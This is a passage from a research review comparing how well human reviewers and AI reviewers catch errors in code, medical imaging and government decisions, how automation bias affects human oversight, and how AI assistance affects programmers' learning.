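As in the open-source records, though, not every rejection means the code had an error. If maintainers turn down a third of the changes that their own projects once accepted, some of their rejections must reflect taste or changed standards. They rejected some AI-written changes because the code didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. With the newer models in the sample, more of the rejected changes had only these style problems.

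Nobody had a complete list of the errors in these pull requests, so the maintainers' detection rate is unknown. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and each had one attempt, without the feedback a human author would normally get. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Even so, the maintainers found functional faults in code that had passed its tests, so a team that replaced its expert reviewers with tests like these would probably merge more faulty changes.

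### People who start from an AI-written review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI-written review helps people find more issues in code. Their 29 participants, nearly all working developers, averaged 11 years of programming experience. They completed 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Participants did a third of the reviews without an existing review to start from and another third starting from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they received a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

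| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | All issues reported (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 |
| Review listing every planted issue | 100% | 9.6 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the people who received them added very few. If they had searched as well as the people working alone and missed issues independently of GPT-4, they would have found about 71%. Instead, they focused on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. They kept 89% of the issues it raised, and the extra ones tended to be minor. One important bug that GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

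An AI-written review didn't save time either, even when it was perfect, because people still had to check each comment against the code.

People kept the correct comments in the perfect review, which shows that a better AI reviewer could greatly raise the team's detection rate. But the person would then mostly be confirming the AI's findings, and the team's detection rate would be close to the AI's own. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has finished theirs. This should keep the person's search independent, although the experiment didn't test it.

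The 50% figure may not apply directly to current work. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and most of the planted issues were problems of structure or documentation rather than bugs that give wrong results. People, not AI, wrote the programs, and each condition had only 24 reviews.

Later evidence doesn't settle the question, because the studies measure different things. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often accepted insecure code from ChatGPT answers that the researchers had manipulated. Security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of the insecure code. This result is more encouraging than the one from Tufano and colleagues, perhaps because people can learn from a general warning what kind of fault to look for, whereas a finished review points them to particular lines.

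Results from ordinary work are mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at companies using automated review. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

People and AI seem to notice different things when they review code. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested, and about 40% of the additional problems it raised were meaningful. The human comments weren't a complete list of faults, so the 10% doesn't measure what share of all faults ChatGPT detects. If people and AI do find such different problems,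 a team loses much of the benefit of using both when one simply follows the other.

### AI reviewers on bugs that people have confirmed

The largest test of AI reviewers working alone is a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from 1,000 pull requests in 98 open-source repositories. Each pull request contained a natural bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, while the rest had escaped review and were reported later. The AI reviewers could explore the whole code base but weren't told that there was a bug. They got credit if the bug appeared among their five most serious findings.

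| AI reviewer | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that escaped human review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% |

The right-hand column is more useful because human reviewers had let all of those bugs through. For both kinds of bugs combined, the best result rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so any figure for AI reviewers soon goes out of date. A review by Claude Opus 5 cost about three dollars.

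The same AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from one large company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public code. To find the others, a reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the program. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop in performance. Some of the rest may be because the models had seen the public projects in training, possibly including the later fixes.

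The AI reviewers opened the faulty file 96% of the time but diagnosed the bug correctly only 56% of the time. Only about 8% of their steps involved running code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Human reviewers can make this mistake too, but it is a particular problem when a coding agent has written the code, the comment and the description.

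The odds of catching a bug also fell as changes got larger, which matters because pull requests have been growing.

The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 reported about six problems per pull request. At most a few of these could be the known bug, and nobody checked whether the rest were real.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1%. The first figure follows from how they built the benchmark, since they took half of the bugs from human review comments. The second adds the AI's share of the other half:

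50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

This assumes that people would have found the same bugs if they had read the AI's review first. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives good reason to doubt this, unless the person and the AI review the code separately.

### Patches that look right and pass the tests

An AI reviewer is most valuable when it catches faults that tests miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but stricter tests and a further check of the labels left 55 marked as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

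The strongest model, Opus 5.5, rejected 33% of the wrong patches at low effort, 53% at medium and 55% at high. At each setting it also rejected two of the 35 correct patches, a false alarm rate of 6%. The two smaller models accepted slightly more of the wrong patches at high effort. More effort helped, but every model at every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

How much a team would gain from AI review depends on how many bad patches it starts with. If 83% of patches are correct before review, as in the Django data, then 91% of those that Opus 5.5 accepts at medium effort are correct. That improvement is worthwhile at about nine cents a review, but roughly one accepted patch in eleven is still wrong.

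These results may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting the patch could have been reasonable. The report clearly required it for only six patches, and the models did best on those. But six is too few for a reliable rate, and Opus 5.5 itself judged what each report required.

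Given only the problem reports, Opus 5.5 could reproduce 67% of the new lines in the official fixes, which suggests that it had seen many of the fixes in training. When it relied on memory of the fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. A patch may look safer to a model when it resembles a fix the model remembers, although harder patches could also explain the difference.

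### Rules that nobody wrote down

Some code, like the duplicate-invoice check, is wrong only because it breaks a business rule. Zietsman (2026) tested whether AI reviewers catch this sort of error by planting one bug in each of 15 short functions and having the reviewers check each function five times. Five of the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as stopping a search one step early, and Claude found all five every time.

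The next five bugs broke conventions in fields such as tax and insurance. Claude found three in every review and a fourth in four out of five reviews, but it never found the fifth, which used the wrong method for estimating interest rates. That code was tidy and its arithmetic was sound, so a reader who didn't know the bond-market convention would see no sign of a problem.

Zietsman then gave five more obscure bugs to four AI tools:

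| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical diagnosis can come first | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

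The fuel bug swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five of its reviews, Claude stated that the swapped values were the official rule, while Gemini caught the bug every time. Using a second model from another company can therefore help, but it didn't help with the diagnosis rule, which none of the tools recognized.

Fifteen bugs are far too few to estimate how often AI reviewers miss such errors, especially since Zietsman chose them to test this weakness. Repeating a review five times doesn't increase the number of bugs tested. Newer models probably know more of these published conventions, but they still can't learn the January invoice rule from public data.

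Someone has to write that rule down or make sure the reviewer can find it in the payment records. Tests based on the correct rules caught the bugs in all three experiments. The tests had an advantage because their author already knew where the bugs were, but the results do show that a rule is simple to check once somebody has stated it.

### The cost of false alarms

A reviewer can catch more defects by objecting more often, but it can also end up rejecting more sound changes. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of this trade-off on AI-written scientific code. The researchers planted defects in some changes and left others alone, then compared several models as the final reviewer. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached it and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the 69 sound changes.

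GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects, 98%, but also raised the most false alarms, rejecting 58% of the sound changes. At that rate, a team with 180 sound pull requests would have about 104 of them rejected, compared with about 10 at the 6% rate that Opus 5.5 had on the Django patches. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol anyway, which makes sense if a wrong scientific result does more harm than a delay. Most of its objections to the sound changes were also about real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so the time spent on them wasn't entirely wasted.

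Some apparent false alarms turn out to be correct. Jin and Chen reported that AI reviewers rejected an average of 60.7% of correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts and suggest fixes, far more than when they didn't. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the work and got 20.3% with the original scoring. The benchmark's checking code had never run some of its tests, so it had labelled faulty programs as correct. With corrected labels, the reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also explained it and suggested fixes.

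When reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the tests 93% of the time. Farrag estimates that asking for explanations and fixes on 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, would add two false alarms and produce about nine working fixes. The exercises were short, with planted bugs and clear requirements, so these rates are probably better than a team would see on a large pull request.

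### Which errors each kind of reviewer catches

The studies used different code and counted different things, so their percentages can't rank people against AI. They do suggest which errors each is likely to catch:

| Kind of error | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar bugs in short code | About half of the wrong assertions | Nearly all |
| Bugs in real pull requests | No reliable rate | Up to 72% of known bugs in public code, fewer in private code |
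| Faults that the tests miss | Experts find some, but the rate is unknown | About half of the wrong Django patches |
| Missing security checks | 2 of 14 engineers noticed one | No rate, though asking directly helped one engineer |
| Breaches of unstated rules | No rate | Anywhere from none to all |

People with experience of the project plausibly have an advantage with unstated rules, since they may know about the suppliers or the aircraft, but none of these experiments measured that advantage.

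People may also be better at spotting code that will be hard to maintain. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers caught maintainability problems relatively well but severe bugs relatively poorly. Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers found the bugs. When a severe bug escapes review, users report it, and it enters the benchmark as a human miss. Users rarely report clumsy code, so the benchmark would have left out most of the maintainability problems that reviewers missed.

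The biggest gap is the lack of an experiment in which professional engineers look for known errors in whole changes written by a current coding agent, some with help from a current AI reviewer and some without. The trial by Tufano and colleagues comes closest, but its AI reviewer is far weaker than today's. Until someone repeats the trial with a current AI reviewer, estimates of how adding one affects a human team will be mostly guesswork.

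Any new trial would also need enough cases to detect an effect. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four ways of running an AI reviewer on the same eight cases, and an apparent gain in detecting planted defects disappeared after a correction for related findings within each case. With only eight cases, a difference could be statistically significant only if at least six cases differed, all in the same direction. Kwon rightly concludes that the design couldn't detect an effect, so the result doesn't show that there was none.

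Errors are also more common in experiments than they usually are at work. Many of the assertions that Kaufman and Murali gave participants were wrong, as were 55 of the 90 Django patches. Rare errors may be easier to miss, like the rare targets in the baggage scans, and participants in an experiment have no queue of other pull requests waiting. A tired engineer whose last 30 reviews turned up nothing may therefore catch fewer than the roughly half of errors caught in experiments, though an engineer who knows the code and can run it may do better. A team can measure its own rate by planting a few harmless errors in ordinary reviews, then removing any that reviewers miss before the code is released.

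## Experiments on checking AI decisions in medicine and government

In a large randomised trial, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers while doing much less scan reading. Software still lacks a trial of this kind, with professionals working alongside an AI checker. Smaller experiments deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice, and many followed it, including some experts. The best evidence from government is a field trial with child-protection workers. No published experiment seems to have tested whether contracting officers or bid evaluators catch an AI system's mistakes.

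### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at routine breast screening to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scans, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored the scans for risk, and one or two radiologists read them depending on the score. The table adds figures from an earlier report on the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

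| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women with a false alarm | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI support, and the difference in false alarms was only seven women.

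Cancers found between screenings matter because they include the ones that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the plausible range was from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the researchers' goal of showing that AI support was at most 20% worse on this measure.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found then or later, which is 338 of about 420 with AI and 262 of about 355 without. Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were found afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, then, most of the extra ones would either have surfaced after the follow-up ended or never have caused trouble. Early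 detection helps in the first case and leads to needless treatment in the second. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no more of the least aggressive early tumours. Useful early detection is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the extra cancers.

### Why the workflow may have worked

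The AI system gave each woman's scans a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. This sorting saved most of the reading time.

Radiologists could see the score while reading each scan. The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists search harder in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. As the baggage-scan experiment showed, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Sorting scans by score puts many of the cancers into a small group, where they are less rare. But a cancer with a low score gets only one reading, which may be less careful.

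The system also marked suspicious spots in the higher-risk scans. These marks were hidden at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of reading a case. Those who followed the instructions searched the scans themselves first, unlike the programmers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, who started from an AI-written review and mostly looked at the parts of the code it flagged.

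The radiologists were also experienced and willing to overrule the system. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening scans for more than five years. They were told to recall every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. They could also learn from tests on the women they recalled. AI support raised cancer detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues think the difference may reflect learning.

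The trial tested all these features together, so it can't show which ones mattered. In two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, AI raised detection by only 4–5%. Those studies used AI differently in the reading process, but they also used different software. The Swedish trial also had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the radiologists added to what the system would have found by itself.

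### When the advice is wrong

The largest drop in accuracy was in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

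Part of a gap like this can arise because the cases with wrong advice are harder. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested doctors and medical students on ear images with invented AI diagnoses. They did worse on the three images with wrong diagnoses even before they saw the advice, and the gap widened afterwards. The problem is also not specific to AI. In another experiment, people wrote all the advice and researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it had that label.

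*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment with 223 dermatologists, found a much smaller drop in accuracy, about 7 percentage points, when the AI's advice was wrong. Accuracy rose by about 3 points when the advice was right. If those effects stayed the same at any error rate, the advice would help on average as long as it was wrong less than 30% of the time, since the gains and losses cancel at 30% (0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7).

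The dermatologists gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less likely to defer to it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view.

#### Whether training or experience protects people

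*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning system on 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One randomly chosen group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

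Even after their training, the physicians could have been better at spotting bad advice. But every physician had the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped. The traffic light may also have worked mainly by flagging suspect answers, as a second AI reviewer would, without making the physicians better at judging for themselves.

The evidence on the effect of experience is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many studies, reports that experts were less likely to follow wrong AI advice. But among the dermatologists, the AI's effect on overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between early-career and established doctors.

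*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* suggests one reason experience might not help much. In 1,300 assessments of ear images, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI 499 times. Professors rejected the recommendations they disagreed with more often than trainees did, 34% of the time compared with 16% for senior residents. When they rejected one, professors were right 42% of the time and senior residents 47%. Those percentages rest on only 26 and 30 rejections, but they give no sign that professors were better at choosing when to overrule the AI.

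In that study, AI support corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and turned 46 right ones wrong. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician had at first agreed with the AI, so at most 13 of the errors came from a clinician giving up a correct answer because the AI disagreed.

Other studies of working AI systems have also found little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with eight pathologists. Their accuracy got worse after AI advice in 0.6% of observations, and they clearly adopted an AI error in 0.2%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias of about 7% among pathologists. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent in that study, but it seemed to make it more severe. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported significant fabrications in 6.5% of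 the AI's answers, and doctors overseeing the AI usually caught them. The 6.5% would not include fabrications that the cardiologists missed.

### When people and AI beat either one alone

Most of these studies test whether AI helps people. A company deciding whether to keep human reviewers also needs to know whether the reviewers improve on the AI's decisions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23.

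The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with:

| Task, from one experiment | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Across the experiments, people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so someone weaker than the AI had many chances to overrule it wrongly.

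The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds almost the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the results allow the second comparison. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Medical Economics, a trade publication, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI didn't beat AI alone.

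Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the mammography trial, where the AI sorted the scans and the radiologists decided whom to recall. For software, this suggests that AI should look for familiar bugs, which it already finds reliably, while people check whether the requirement is right. If people also second-guess every bug report, they may reject correct ones. There can still be reasons other than average accuracy to keep a person in charge of the decision, such as having someone who is responsible for mistakes.

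### Officials who receive algorithmic advice

The strongest government experiment is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in US child protection with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate, and can visit only about 30% of them. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk of a child entering foster care within two years.

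In the group with scores, hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them from digging through a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed, such as who now lived in the home. The gains were mostly in the more complex cases.

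Grimon and Mills estimate that workers given the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They simulated that comparison because an algorithm couldn't legally or practically be left to decide by itself. The trial is good evidence that advice can improve officials' decisions, but it included no deliberately wrong scores, so it doesn't show how many errors the teams would have caught.

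Results elsewhere are less encouraging. In an experiment reported by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and followed a discriminatory AI system as readily as one designed to be fair. Most were the kind of professionals a law might name as overseers, though they weren't public officials. In other experiments, citizens and 1,345 civil servants trusted an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. They therefore showed no special deference to machines in those tasks, but people can still follow bad advice from either source.

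### Green's critique of human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, a rule that an agency can satisfy by having an official rubber-stamp the machine's output. Others require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, or that their oversight be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly use that freedom badly. For example, London police judged three times as many face-recognition matches to be correct as actually were, and US judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing.

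Green argues that if people can't catch the errors, requiring them to check makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for failures from the agency that chose the system to the employee who signed off. In Green's example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that the score isn't worth having if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, a warning to the judge isn't enough of a safeguard.

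Some of the evidence for this argument may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. In the studies where experts did something like their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. The child-protection trial is consistent with this, and Green acknowledges that staff using a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. But the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were also experts doing a familiar task.

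Other researchers reply that Green's question is too general. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) instead examines when oversight works. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions from earlier work: the overseer must be able to change the outcome, understand the situation, stay in control of their own behaviour and want to do the job properly. A reviewer with 40 pull requests waiting might be able to reject each one but lack the time to understand it.

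These replies weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they have little bearing on the proposed remedy. Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. Gaube and colleagues also accept that oversight can create an illusion of control, and they call for ways to test it. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) agrees that adding a person doesn't by itself produce better outcomes. A rule that an official must approve every AI-drafted bid evaluation would need the same kind of evidence that the oversight works.

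### Contracting officers and bid evaluators

No study seems to have tested yet whether procurement staff find mistakes in AI-written work. The closest is an exploratory survey that showed US defence acquisition professionals criteria for judging bids, some written by people and some by AI. Respondents had less confidence in the AI-written criteria, but the survey did not measure whether anyone found a mistake.

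Research proposals are a rough substitute for bids. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written proposals similar scores, of about 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written proposals an average of 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 showed almost the same gap. Neither model favoured text written by its own company's AI. If bid evaluators started from AI scores like these, a company that wrote its bid without AI could be at a disadvantage before anyone read it. An experiment could test this by giving evaluators the same bids with and without AI scores, and making some of the scores deliberately wrong.

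### What should carry over to software and procurement

How well the medical results apply depends on how often there is something to find, how soon people learn they were wrong, and how much a check costs.

| | Mammography | Code review | Bid evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of what reviewers look for | 7–8 cancers per 1,000 women | Higher: in open source, 23–37 merged changes per 1,000 needed a verified repair within a month | Unknown |
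| Feedback | Tests after a recall; up to two years for a missed cancer | Minutes from tests, weeks or more from users | Often years, and almost never for a rejected bid |
| Cost of a check | Usually four standard images | Low if a test can settle it, high for large changes | High, with long documents and few clear right answers |

The finding most likely to carry over to software and acquisition work is that people should form their own view before seeing the AI's. Research in radiology and other clinical fields supports this, as does code review research, though less directly, and the finding doesn't depend on what is being reviewed. Bid evaluators could record their scores before opening the AI's. Engineers could do the same with small or risky changes, but reading every pull request in full and independently would use up the time that AI was supposed to save.

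Sorting work by risk should suit software better than procurement. The mammography system's makers could check its scores against confirmed cancers. A software company can check scores against its history of bugs and repairs, though reverts and follow-up fixes are crude measures. An agency has far fewer purchases to check against, and it never learns how the losing bidders would have performed.

The drops under wrong advice probably won't be the same size in software work. In those experiments, 30% or even half of the advice was wrong, and doctors can't run an image to see whether it fails, as reviewers often can with code. But checking has to be easy enough for people to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when each correction took extra effort. By that logic, automation bias should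 be weaker for a small change with a good test than for a large pull request or a summary of a 300-page bid.

Bid evaluation most resembles the child-protection trial, because a team discusses each case and has information that the algorithm lacks. But the social workers' advice was a single number from a simple statistical model, and they knew what information went into it. An AI summary of a bid can omit or invent a condition, and an evaluator can find that out only by reading the bid.

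## Studies of how AI use affects the skill to check it

In the short experiments run so far, people who let AI write their code tended to learn less from the work. The evidence that AI erodes skills people already have is much weaker. It comes mainly from one study of doctors, and two longer studies found no such loss. "Deskilling" covers both problems, but an expert who is out of practice may only need to practice again, while a beginner who never learned to debug needs teaching.

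### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks in Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, but all had more than a year of Python experience, and more than half had coded for at least seven years. Half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that saw their code and would write the whole solution if asked.

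One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The other was to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Participants had 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

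The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. If so, an assistant that prevents errors also removes the practice that teaches people to recognise them. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned the comparison by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

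### Delegating and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How participants used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
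| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers without AI. The 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. It makes sense that explanations would help, because someone who asks why the code works has to think about the answer instead of just pasting it in.

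But participants chose these patterns themselves. Curious or able programmers may be more likely to ask why something works, and they might have scored well anyway, so the table could look the same even if asking questions taught nobody anything. The groups are also very small. A proper test would randomly assign some people to delegate and others to ask for explanations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews this research, found three studies that randomised the conditions people worked under, but none that randomised whether the person or the AI did the thinking.

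*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it was cheap. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Here too, the help may not have caused the worse results, because weaker puzzle-solvers probably ask for help more often in the first place.

An experiment in high-school mathematics gives better evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes how Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary ChatGPT interface and others a tutor that offered hints. The ordinary version raised grades in practice sessions by 48% but lowered grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. The tutor also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. Because the researchers decided which kind of help students got, differences in the students' curiosity can't explain the result.

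The Trio experiment has other limits. The session took about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the AI group would have caught up on their next Trio project. Participants also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm, because writing a question for a chat assistant at least makes people think about the task.

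### When an agent writes the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about the code they had just submitted. Half of these questions asked what the code contained, which favours students who typed it themselves. The gap also appeared on questions about what a piece of code was for, but not on questions about how the website would behave if the code changed. Of the four question types, this last one may be the closest to code review.

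Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better because they started from better code. After adjusting for that difference, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent group did worse. A team could easily miss this problem, since the first version works and the problem appears only when someone has to change the code without help.

Careful review seemed to help a little. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically. But the careful reviewers also knew more to begin with, and they still scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code. The students worked on a small game with GPT-4.1, so an engineer who spends weeks supervising changes to the same program may come to understand it much better.

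### Studies that find no harm, or a gain

Among programming students, the average effect of AI use on learning appears close to zero. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 participants in total. When the final exam barred AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower (Hedges' g) than those who had learned without it, with a plausible range from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher. When students could use AI in the exam, they scored 0.76 higher.

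This doesn't contradict the Trio experiment, because students on a course have weeks to practise and teachers can decide how they use AI. But the near-zero average counts against the view that AI access by itself ruins learning. It also shows how badly an employer could misjudge an applicant who takes a coding test with AI.

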